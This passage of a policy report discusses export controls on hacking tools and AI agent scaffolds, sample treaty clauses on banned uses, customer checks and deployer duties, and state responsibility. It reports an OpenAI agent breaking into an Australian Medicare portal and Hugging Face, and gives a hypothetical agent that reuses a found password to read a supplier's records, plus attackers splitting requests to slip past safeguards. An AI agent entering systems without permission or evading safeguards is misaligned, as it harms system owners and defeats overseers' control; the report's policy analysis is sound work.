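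Just Security doubted that the wording would achieve this. A program that installs spyware may contain little more than an instruction to install a file, so it is hard to say whether the instruction is "specially designed" for spyware or could install anything. The entry on technology also meant that a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it.

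### The American proposal and the exemptions

The EU adopted the entries fairly quickly. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American controls on dual-use exports, proposed its version in May 2015. The proposal expressly covered products for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. It also treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology.

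The proposal drew almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts them into three main objections: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, licensing would burden legitimate security work, and the control on development technology could cripple research. In one example from the comments, cited in Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*, a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's software but cannot warn the company until the US government grants a licence.

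*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes the campaign that followed. Google criticised the rules as dangerously broad and vague, and security companies formed a coalition against them. Human rights groups were divided. Several had campaigned for the 2013 entries, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, sided with the industry. The department withdrew the proposal in July 2015.

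The United States then tried to have the concept of intrusion software removed from the list altogether, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa. It did not succeed, but in December 2017 the members published three changes:

- The entry now refers to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes malicious tools more precisely than "operation" or "communication".
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure, which means working with the people responsible for fixing a flaw, or to incident response, which means sharing information with those dealing with an attack.
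- The control on software no longer applies to products that only provide basic updates with the permission of the system's owner.

### The rule of October 2021

The Bureau published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in January 2022. The rule adopts the amended entries and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most sales without an application.

| Recipient of a controlled hacking tool | Does the exporter need a licence? |
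|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under a US embargo | Yes |
| A government body of a country that the US lists as a security or weapons concern | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus |
| A private organisation in a smaller group of those countries | Yes, unless it is a bank, insurer, health provider or US subsidiary, or the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
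| Almost anyone else | No |
| Any recipient who the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without permission | Yes |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* show that the rule leaves much out. The negotiators intentionally left exploits themselves uncontrolled. Software that anyone can obtain is exempt. Running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States against a client abroad does not count as an export, because no copy leaves the country. Many commercial testing tools also fall under older controls on encryption, so the new entry does not apply to them.

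These exemptions addressed most of the researchers' complaints. They also let a company offer a controlled tool to foreign customers over the internet, as long as the software stays on the company's own servers.

### Licences, refusals and effect on the spyware trade

For the United States, the main figures are the Bureau's forecasts from 2021. It expected about 50 shipments a year under the new intrusion-software entries to need a licence application and about 1,010 to qualify for the exception. It expected the rule as a whole to bring 170 new applications and 84 hours of paperwork. These numbers are rough, because the Bureau had no data on the new entries and extrapolated from total American exports of telecommunications and computer services. The 84 hours cover only the form, and a company may spend far longer working out whether its product is on the list.

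The EU publishes licensing results only for cyber-surveillance items as a group. SIPRI's *Export controls and spyware* (2025) describes these as the tools that intelligence and police agencies use to collect communications data covertly. According to the Council of the EU, member states received 320 export applications for such items in 2024, approved 293 and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 4%. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 233 of the applications were for telecommunications interception systems and only 18 for intrusion software.

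Eighteen applications across the EU in a year could mean the controls discourage sales, since companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. It could also mean that sellers have moved abroad, classify their products as something else, or sell mostly within the EU, where an export licence is usually unnecessary. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Korzak concludes that nobody can properly assess the controls until governments systematically collect and publish data on applications, approvals and refusals.

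Other evidence suggests the effect was limited. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation into the Israeli company NSO Group, reported that several EU governments had apparently used the company's Pegasus spyware. A European Parliament committee found in 2023 that some had broken EU law in doing so. European export controls could not have prevented this, because the governments were buying from abroad. Israel has voluntarily adopted many of the Wassenaar controls, but Korzak writes that its rules on intrusion software are less strict. Companies can also avoid licensing by moving their offices to a more lenient country.

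The controls still have some value, though it is modest for the most concrete international attempt so far to regulate commercial spyware. A government that licenses a sale knows who the buyer is and can refuse the worst customers. Korzak also credits the 2013 entries with bringing human rights into a regime that had previously weighed trade against security.

### What carries over to scaffolds

Scaffolds and hacking tools are hard to define for the same reasons. Both are general-purpose code that people share publicly, and a drafter can describe them only by what they do. An agent that looks for security flaws does much the same work whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Researchers and companies would probably resist a broad entry on scaffolds, as they resisted controls on intrusion software in 2015. The opposition would likely be larger this time, because far more of them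 write scaffolds than exploits.

Export law has two tests for how closely software or technical information ("technology") must be tied to a controlled purpose, and a 2026 SIPRI analysis applies them to AI. Software is often controlled because it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" to achieve the listed performance. A trained model could conceivably count as either software or technology. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required, even where the finished model is controlled. Training data is different, because a developer who selects and labels it for a particular purpose leaves evidence of that purpose.

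The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. A coding agent that gives a model a command line and a file editor resembles a basic algorithm, because it can be used for almost any task. A scaffold is much easier to call specially designed if it comes with stored attack procedures, tools for stealing passwords and instructions for avoiding detection. SIPRI warns that some states already interpret this test more strictly than others, and that even exporters and licensing officials find it hard to apply.

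The existing Wassenaar entry therefore seems to cover some agents. A scaffold specially designed to make a model write intrusion software and plant it on other people's machines is software for generating and delivering intrusion software, even though a model does the writing. But the entry would not cover an agent that logs in with stolen passwords without using intrusion software, or one that helps someone produce a pathogen.

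Just Security noted that surveillance systems require a lot of human time and supporting software, while an exploit can be small. Controlling the system therefore meant controlling the part that was hard to build. The hard part of an AI agent, by contrast, is the model. In the tests by Liu and Han described earlier, a scaffold that gave the model only a command line usually performed about as well as elaborate commercial ones. A licence requirement for scaffolds would therefore restrict the component that a buyer could most easily replace.

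Spyware and scaffolds also differ in their customers and how they are distributed. Spyware companies sell finished products with technical support, mainly to governments, so an official can examine a contract and a named buyer. Scaffolds are mostly downloaded for free or run on the seller's servers. SIPRI notes that electronic transfers are much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods, and that detecting violations requires specialised audits using digital forensics.

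Scaffolds also do badly on the Wassenaar selection criteria. They are easy to obtain outside the member states, governments have little ability to control their export, and nobody has yet produced a clear specification of a dangerous one. The criteria are non-binding guidance, and members listed intrusion software despite similar weaknesses, but a state that opposed a new entry could cite all three problems.

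### A sample entry

The entry below follows the Wassenaar style and borrows the 2017 exemptions. It assumes that a technical body keeps an annex naming the tests, a reference model, a token budget and a publicly available reference scaffold.

> 1. Software specially designed or modified to direct an AI model through a series of actions without human approval of each one, if:
>    (a) it contains instructions, tools or data specially designed for defeating the protections of computer systems, or for making a chemical or biological agent named in the annex; and
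>    (b) with the reference model and token budget, it scores at least 10 percentage points higher than the reference scaffold on the relevant test, averaged over five runs.
> 2. Technology required to develop the software described in paragraph 1.
> 3. This entry does not apply to software or technology in the public domain.
> 4. This entry does not apply to a transfer made to fix a security flaw or deal with an attack, if the recipient is responsible for doing so.

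Condition (a) concerns signs of purpose in the code itself. Condition (b) provides the objective specification that the selection criteria call for, and follows SIPRI's suggestion that new list entries for AI include measurable parameters. The margin has to be wide because identical runs can differ by up to 6 points. The comparison is with another scaffold because almost any scaffold would beat a bare model.

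### Four cases

| Case | Existing intrusion-software entry | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that anyone can download | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commercial agent that tests its customers' defences by attacking them | Often covered, unless the encryption controls apply | Covered if it scores well enough |
| Attack platform sold privately | Covered if the buyer receives a copy | Covered if the buyer receives a copy and it scores well enough |
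| Attack scaffold written by an AI on request | Arguably covered if the code crosses a border | The same, but only if somebody tests it |

**The open-source coding agent** does not meet condition (a), because its developers did not build it for attacks, and paragraph 3 exempts it anyway. This is the right result for a tool that many thousands of programmers use. However, someone who adds a few pages of attack instructions has modified it for the purpose described in condition (a). Using the new version without sending it abroad is not an export, and publishing it is exempt under paragraph 3. An export list therefore restricts publishing a dangerous scaffold less than selling it to one foreign customer.

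**The defensive tool** shows where the entry covers too much. To test whether a bank's network is secure, an agent has to attack it as a criminal would, so it will usually meet condition (a). Condition (b) makes this worse because it requires a licence for excellent tools but not for weak ones. Paragraph 4 helps when a company shares a particular flaw with the people who can fix it, but it does not cover ordinary sales. Similarly, in its answers on the 2021 rule, the Bureau says that a general aim of improving a customer's security does not qualify for the exemption.

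A licence exception like the American one would solve much of this problem by letting companies sell to private customers in most countries. But defenders in the remaining countries, including many government agencies, would have to wait for a licence while attackers there used whatever they could download.

The entry is meant for **private attack platforms**. Suppose a company builds a set of agents that break into a network, stay hidden and copy files, and sells them to foreign police forces. The company would need a licence, and under the American rule it could not use the exception if it had reason to know that the buyer would attack systems without permission. The offence of exporting without a licence would also be simple to prove, because an investigator would not have to show which computers the buyer attacked.

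The seller could still avoid the rule by keeping the software on its own servers and selling access, or by moving to a country outside the regime. Criminals would not apply for a licence. The sample entry would also miss the seller's platform if it beat the reference scaffold by only 8 points, although the existing entry, which has no performance test, might cover it.

An export list almost completely fails to cover **a scaffold written on request**. Suppose a user in one country asks a model hosted in another to write an agent that breaks into routers. If the model complies, its reply carries software across a border. The exporter is presumably the company that runs the model, but no employee has seen the code, and the company cannot apply for a licence before each answer. Nobody will have measured the scaffold's score either, so nobody will know whether condition (b) applies. If the user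 runs an open-weight model at home, the scaffold never crosses a border.

The model itself is unlikely to count as technology under paragraph 2. It can explain how to write an attack scaffold, but it can also explain many unrelated tasks, and such a general ability would rarely meet the "required" test. A drafter who wants to stop models from writing such code would do better to place a duty on the companies that run them.

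### Ways to change the entry

Dropping condition (b) would extend the control to the platform that scores 8 points above the reference, and would spare exporters an expensive test. It would also extend the control to every student project that contains an attack tool, unless the student published the code. On balance, an agreement that includes a generous licence exception should drop the condition, because officials can judge a commercial product's purpose from its documentation and marketing more easily than they can reproduce its score.

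Removing the public-domain exemption would be a much larger step. Anyone posting a scaffold with attack functions online would first need government permission, including researchers who publish such tools so that defenders can learn from them. The history of encryption controls suggests that such a rule could be hard to sustain. The Wassenaar members extended their controls on strong encryption in 1998, but within about two years the EU had abolished most of its internal controls and the United States had relaxed its own for exports to EU countries and several others. Ruohonen and Kimppa attribute the long retreat partly to commercial demand for encryption, and demand for AI agents is at least as strong.

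Remote access is a more promising target, because a company that sells access to an attack platform has servers, customers and payment records. A list entry alone cannot cover it, since national law defines what counts as an export. American law has begun to address remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from countries of concern. The rule still works by controlling the shipment of a physical object, and a scaffold involves no such shipment.

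States can also control an unlisted item because of its intended use. The EU's 2021 regulation contains a clause that does this for surveillance tools linked to repression, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. For scaffolds, such a clause may be more useful than any technical description, because intended use distinguishes a defensive tool from an attack platform.

For attack software, drafters should start with the existing Wassenaar entry on intrusion software. The Wassenaar members could each issue guidance that the entry covers scaffolds specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software. SIPRI recommends that governments publish this kind of guidance on how they apply the two tests to AI. Guidance needs no new consensus, so Russia could not block it. The Wassenaar lists do not bind China or Israel, so the agreement itself would have to impose an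 equivalent duty on them.

If states still want a new entry, they should show the draft to security researchers before adopting it, as Ruohonen and Kimppa recommended after the 2015 dispute. They should also agree to publish the yearly number of applications, approvals and refusals under that entry alone, so that after a few years they can decide whether to keep it.

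## Writing obligations on deployment and use

Export lists work badly for agent code because a bank's security team and a thief can use the same program. Duties on use avoid this problem by regulating what someone does with an AI system, regardless of who wrote it or how much compute went into it. These duties work best when a company controls access to the model and can refuse, record or report requests, and worst when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

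### Banned uses

The simplest duty is a ban, which an agreement could word like this:

> No party may use an AI system for any of the following purposes, and each party must make it a crime for anyone under its jurisdiction to do so knowingly:
> (a) developing or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon;
> (b) disrupting the computers that run electricity, water or hospital services; or
> (c) selecting and attacking a person without a human decision to attack.

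Item (b) applies to a person who tells an agent to shut down a city's water pumps, whether they use a commercial service or their own copy of Kimi K2.5, and whatever the model's training compute. Most countries already punish such an attack, so the ban changes little for that person. It matters more for governments, which would be making a promise to each other, and for providers, which would get an agreed list of requests to refuse. Governments might accept item (b) only in a weaker form. In the stages Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China promise only not to be the first to launch such attacks.

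### What states agreed on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed item (c) for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

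The conference followed three years of work by a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted its final report on 4 September. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), shows how specific a duty on use can be. It would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission without human involvement, and its operators should be able to deactivate it in time.

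That draft, however, uses "should" for these concrete measures. It uses "it is prohibited" mainly for weapons and attacks that break international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already binds states. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes this law, proposes a treaty that goes further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

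States agreed on the final wording but still disagreed about what it meant. At a meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said each state should choose its own form of human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law. A drafter who wants a new duty should therefore write "must", set measurable limits, and state that the duty adds to existing law.

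The definition's boundaries are also unclear. Earlier drafts covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The adopted version covers components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include a sensor merely because it can feed data to a weapon. The set of components could also change from one attack to the next. Civilian agents raise the same difficulty, since a browser, a search engine and a customer database all operate together with a model. Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by placing the duty on whoever starts the agent and gives it access to those tools.

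### Controls triggered by end use

A catch-all control requires an export licence for something that is on no control list, because of what the buyer will do with it. As SIPRI explains, existing catch-all controls apply to software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. They also apply to military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. An agreement could extend them to AI:

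> An exporter needs a licence to transfer, or provide remote access to, any AI model, data or software if it knows, has reason to know, or has been warned by the national authority that the recipient will use the item for:
> (a) a purpose banned by this agreement; or
> (b) a military purpose in a country named in the annex.

Suppose a company sells a model that sorts photographs of crops, and a foreign buyer pays it to retrain the model to recognise armoured vehicles in drone footage. Neither version is on a control list. Existing controls already require a licence if the buyer's country is under a UN embargo, but otherwise they usually do not, because the weapons are conventional. Under the clause, the company would need a licence if the country was in the annex or if the drones would attack people without a human decision.

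SIPRI suggests that states declare which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers. So far states have no convention on which military and security uses of AI deserve the strictest treatment. Without one, a seller refused permission in one country can move its business to another.

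The weak point is that exporters may not know what their products will be used for. The crop company knows what it is building because the buyer ordered it, but a company that sells a general-purpose model may learn nothing about the end use. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers do not even realise they are exporters. Covering "remote access" closes a gap left by the control on hacking tools, but it also makes every provider with foreign customers an exporter. Most of these providers would need a routine way to find out who their customers are.

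### Customer checks by inference providers

Several researchers want companies that rent out computing power to follow rules like those that require banks to identify their customers. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. The proposal suits training, where a few identifiable customers commit to long jobs. Inference providers receive enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs, and Ansari finds that nobody has worked out how the checks would work for them.

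A threshold keeps the burden manageable:

> 1. An inference provider must confirm a customer's identity and line of work before it:
>    (a) generates more than 10 billion tokens for that customer in any 30 days; or
>    (b) gives the customer access to an ability on the agreed list of dangerous abilities.
> 2. The provider must treat accounts under common control as one customer.
> 3. A company that resells access must carry out the same checks on its own customers.

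Ten billion tokens would cost $25,000 at Composer 2.5's output price and about $500,000 at GPT-6 Astra's. An outside customer who repeated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run at the same pace would pass the threshold in about seven hours. Large software firms would also pass it through ordinary work, but a provider could confirm their identity once and make no further checks.

The clause needs paragraph 1(b), however, because volume is a poor sign of danger. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent for less than $36. Paragraph 3 matters because a reseller hides the real user from the provider. When Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks, Fireworks could have checked Cursor but not the programmers who use Cursor's products.

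The clause requires providers to verify who the customer is but does not cover the content of requests. This protects privacy, but it lets a verified customer request anything the provider's other safeguards allow.

### Limits on who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model with similar hacking ability. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Instead of limiting who could use the model, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker one.

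An agreement could require both steps:

> 1. While a model is on the restricted list, its provider may give access only to organisations that protect the services named in the annex and have passed a security check. The provider must apply the same conditions to applicants from every member state.
> 2. The provider may open the model to the public once an independent tester confirms that the model's safeguards keep its dangerous abilities below the agreed limit.

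Under paragraph 1, a Brazilian hospital network could apply on the same terms as an American bank. Anthropic chose its own participants, which a company is free to do, but other governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that lets one country's firms repair their systems first. They would also want a say in who carries out the security check.

Restricting a model to approved defenders gives them time to repair flaws before others can use a similar one. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a model restricted in April may have a freely available equivalent within a year. The benefit depends on how many flaws the defenders repair before then.

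Restricting requests can leave a defender who asks a legitimate question about an attack with the weaker model, while an attacker who divides the job into harmless-looking steps may still get the stronger one. Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did for 11 months. Providers should therefore have to send test requests through their safeguards every day and report any failure.

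### Duties on agents

The duties above depend largely on what a user wants to do. An agent can also cause damage that nobody wanted, so its deployer needs duties that apply whatever anyone intended:

> The deployer must name a person who can stop the agent at any time and who answers for its operation. The deployer must ensure that the agent's messages and connections carry a code identifying the deployer. The deployer must limit in advance the agent's running time, its spending and the systems it may enter, and must prevent the agent from changing these limits. The deployer must record the agent's actions where the agent cannot alter the record, and keep the record for a year. If the agent enters a system without permission or causes other serious harm, the deployer must tell the victim and the national authority within five days of finding out.

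Paragraphs 1 and 3 adapt the draft by the GGE on LAWS, which calls for a responsible chain of command and limits on duration and area. That draft requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents but not to tell outsiders, so paragraph 5 adds that duty. The deadline is the one the EU code of practice sets for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Suppose a software firm tells an agent to fix a billing fault. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old file and uses it to read the supplier's customer records. If the connection carries the identifying code, the supplier can see whose agent it was and call the named person, who stops the agent. The record of the agent's actions shows which files it opened, so the supplier knows which customers to warn.

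Each part can fail. An agent that logs in with a stolen password through an ordinary browser looks like a person, and the receiving system may never ask for a code. The deployer can also omit the code deliberately. Naming a person can be a formality. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the agents sent each other more than eight messages a second, too many for anyone to read as they came. For large groups of agents, the limits in paragraph 3 matter most because they take effect without anyone watching.

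### Four cases

| Case | Duties that apply | Main way they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with bad intent on a commercial service | Ban, customer check, access limit | False identities, or a job divided into harmless-looking requests |
| Agent that causes harm nobody intended | Agent duties | The deployer does not notice or does not report |
| Developer's use of a model inside its own company | Ban, and agent duties if "deployer" includes the developer | Nobody outside the company can see the use |
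| Open-weight model on a private machine | Ban | Nobody sees the use at all |

These duties work best for commercial customers. Ansari reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. However, this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. A skilled user can spread requests over many false accounts. An agreement between rival states also has to plan for a state with ample resources running the service itself. Ansari rates none of the twenty methods adequate in that case, because the state could misreport which model it is running or tamper with the checks.

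Bans and customer checks are nearly useless against accidental harm, since the customer is honest and has no banned purpose, but the agent duties do apply. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. A five-day reporting deadline would have shortened that delay if OpenAI had recognised the breach promptly. Because the deadline runs from discovery, deployers can gain time to report problems by looking for them less carefully. Drafters can reduce this incentive by requiring deployers to review their records at fixed intervals and by running the deadline from when a reasonable review would have found the harm.

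Most duties don't cover internal use, because a laboratory that runs a model for its own staff has no customer to check and has released nothing. Ansari reports that the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has developed the practical rules. A drafter should define deployment to include giving a model to one's own staff or agents. Even then, incident reports would miss the effect that Scher and colleagues fear most, faster AI research, because it causes no incident. The agreement would need companies to report something else, such as the share of their inference compute that goes to AI research. Each company would decide which work counts as research, so an outside assessor would have to check a sample.

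The ban still makes the conduct illegal on a private machine, but nobody is there to carry out the other duties. Sixteen H100s running a model the size of K2 at full speed could generate 10 billion tokens in about 11 hours, and no provider would count them. Catch-all controls help little because of the public-domain exemption. According to Ansari, controls on a platform outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but a private machine has no such platform. Someone who rents the chips is easier to reach, because the rental company at least knows who is paying.

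### Whether duties on use are enough

One school of thought holds that the risk from AI lies in how people use it and how well society copes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly its effects appear. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet. They want institutional reform and regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

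There is a strong practical argument for this view. Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a strategy that relied only on keeping them from malicious users, or only on aligning them, would fail. Many harms also require more than a model. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill, and acquiring each of these gives a supplier or an investigator a chance to intervene. A limit on training affects cancer researchers and poisoners alike, while rules on use can be adapted to each setting.

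Barnett and Scher and colleagues take the opposing view that once a dangerous model exists, its use becomes too dispersed to police, since a few chips can run it. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 groups can run a model, one in a hundred wants to do serious damage, and the authorities stop 99% of those, then one still succeeds. That would be an excellent enforcement record against fraud or ordinary hacking, but a catastrophe if the one success were an engineered pandemic.

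The disagreement is therefore about how much harm a single undetected user can do and whether defences can limit it. Kapoor and colleagues offer some evidence that the danger is further off than their opponents think. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that a model can contribute a lot to AI development without writing a good paper alone. Hacking also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, on which even Kapoor and colleagues describe rapid progress.

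The two positions are more compatible than they look. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Limits on training and on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models can provide that time, and stronger institutions can use it. Duties on use and better defences are probably enough for a model whose worst likely misuse a society could absorb, but they are not enough for one that could help a single group kill on a large scale, because the fourth case has no remedy once the weights are published.

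Drafters can still improve the odds in that case with a duty on the people who run likely targets:

> Each party must ensure that operators of the services named in the annex repair a serious security flaw within 14 days of learning of it, or disconnect the affected system.

A deadline for repairing or switching off vulnerable control systems protects a water company equally whether the attacker is an AI company's customer, a runaway AI agent or a stranger with a downloaded model, because nobody has to identify the attacker first. Small utilities would need money and staff to meet the deadline, and some old control systems cannot be repaired or switched off that quickly, so the agreement would have to fund the work as well as require it.

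## Making states answerable for private deployers

Companies would carry out most of the duties proposed so far, but companies do not join treaties. A state that joins makes promises to the other members and then has to pass laws that make its companies comply. If a company still causes harm abroad, the injured state has two ways to hold the company's home state responsible. It can show that the company's act counts as the state's own (attribution), or that the state neglected its duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private parties under its control (due diligence).

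An ordinary AI company's conduct will rarely be attributable to its home state. Due diligence is more promising, but states disagree about whether it applies to computer networks, so an agreement should state the duty in full.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the attribution rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state answers for its own organs, for companies that exercise governmental powers under its law, and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also answers for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

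Courts apply the control test strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. The Court still refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

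By that standard, a licence, a subsidy or a research contract would not make a laboratory's deployment an act of state. A state would be responsible for an intrusion if its intelligence agency told a contractor to send an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network. It would also be responsible if one of its own ministries ran the agent, and it could hardly excuse itself by saying that the agent had exceeded its instructions, since states answer for officials who exceed theirs.

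### How courts built the due diligence standard

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949, because it found that Albania watched the strait too closely for anyone to have mined it without Albania's knowledge, and Albania did not warn the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but a victim state that cannot investigate on foreign soil may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

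In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over mills on the river between them, one of which belonged to a private Finnish company. The ICJ said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental damage across the border. This includes adopting suitable rules, enforcing them and monitoring private operators. Uruguay lost on procedure because it had authorised the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. Argentina failed to prove that the Finnish company's mill had caused unlawful pollution.

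The seabed advisory opinion of 2011 is the closest model for an AI agreement, because it concerns a treaty under which private companies may explore the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsor's duty to "ensure" compliance means doing its utmost, without guaranteeing the result. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves. A contract with the company is not enough, so the sponsor must pass and enforce laws. A sponsor that has done all this does not have to pay for damage the company still causes. Because this would leave some victims uncompensated, the Chamber suggested a trust fund.

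Under the International Law Commission's other 2001 text, on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities, states should authorise risky activities in advance, assess the risk, consult the states likely to be affected and warn them without delay in an emergency. The text covers activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. It applies only to harm through "physical consequences", so it would cover an AI agent that opened a dam's gates but probably not one that copied a ministry's files. States have never turned the text into a treaty.

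The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied due diligence to a very large number of private emitters. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The wrong is the failure to regulate, so the emissions themselves need not be attributed to the state. The same reasoning would suit AI, where a state would be at fault for leaving deployers unregulated.

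Together these texts give a claimant four things to show.

| Element | What the injured state has to show | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The other government knew of the danger, or should have known | Corfu Channel |
| Capacity | It had the legal power and practical means to act | Climate opinion |
| Seriousness | The risk was significant, with stricter duties as it grows | The Commission's articles on prevention; seabed opinion |
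| Reasonable measures | Its rules, enforcement, monitoring or warnings fell short | Pulp Mills; seabed opinion |

The climate opinion lets a state's capabilities affect what others can expect of it, but the Seabed Chamber held rich and poor sponsoring states to generally the same duties, because companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest. Companies can move AI services more easily than mining equipment, so the Chamber's approach, combined with funding and training for states that need them, is safer for an AI agreement.

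### Whether the duty applies in cyberspace

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed by computer. The group listed this as a voluntary norm, and states have disagreed ever since about whether international law also requires it.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan say that states have a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, and the African Union took the same view in a 2024 common position. They treat due diligence as a general rule that applies to new technology unless states make an exception. The ICJ's wording in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment was broad enough to support this.

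The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand are unconvinced. They say that a customary rule for cyberspace needs evidence that states follow it and believe the law requires them to. In its statement, published by the United Nations in 2021, the United States said it had found no such evidence. These governments can also point out that states deliberately used "should" in the 2015 norm. Under a binding rule, countries that host many data centres would also have the most to police.

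Australia's published position is somewhere in between. Under it, a state that is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and able to stop it, "should take reasonable steps to do so". Strictly, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act, so the position would not cover a private company's agent unless its conduct were attributed to a government.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and no international court has settled the question. A state injured by a foreign AI company therefore cannot rely on the duty, especially against the United States.

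### The Medicare portal breach

One case shows how far the general standard reaches. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency.

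The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

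Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, writes that the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI found it while reviewing past activity after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have given partial information sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

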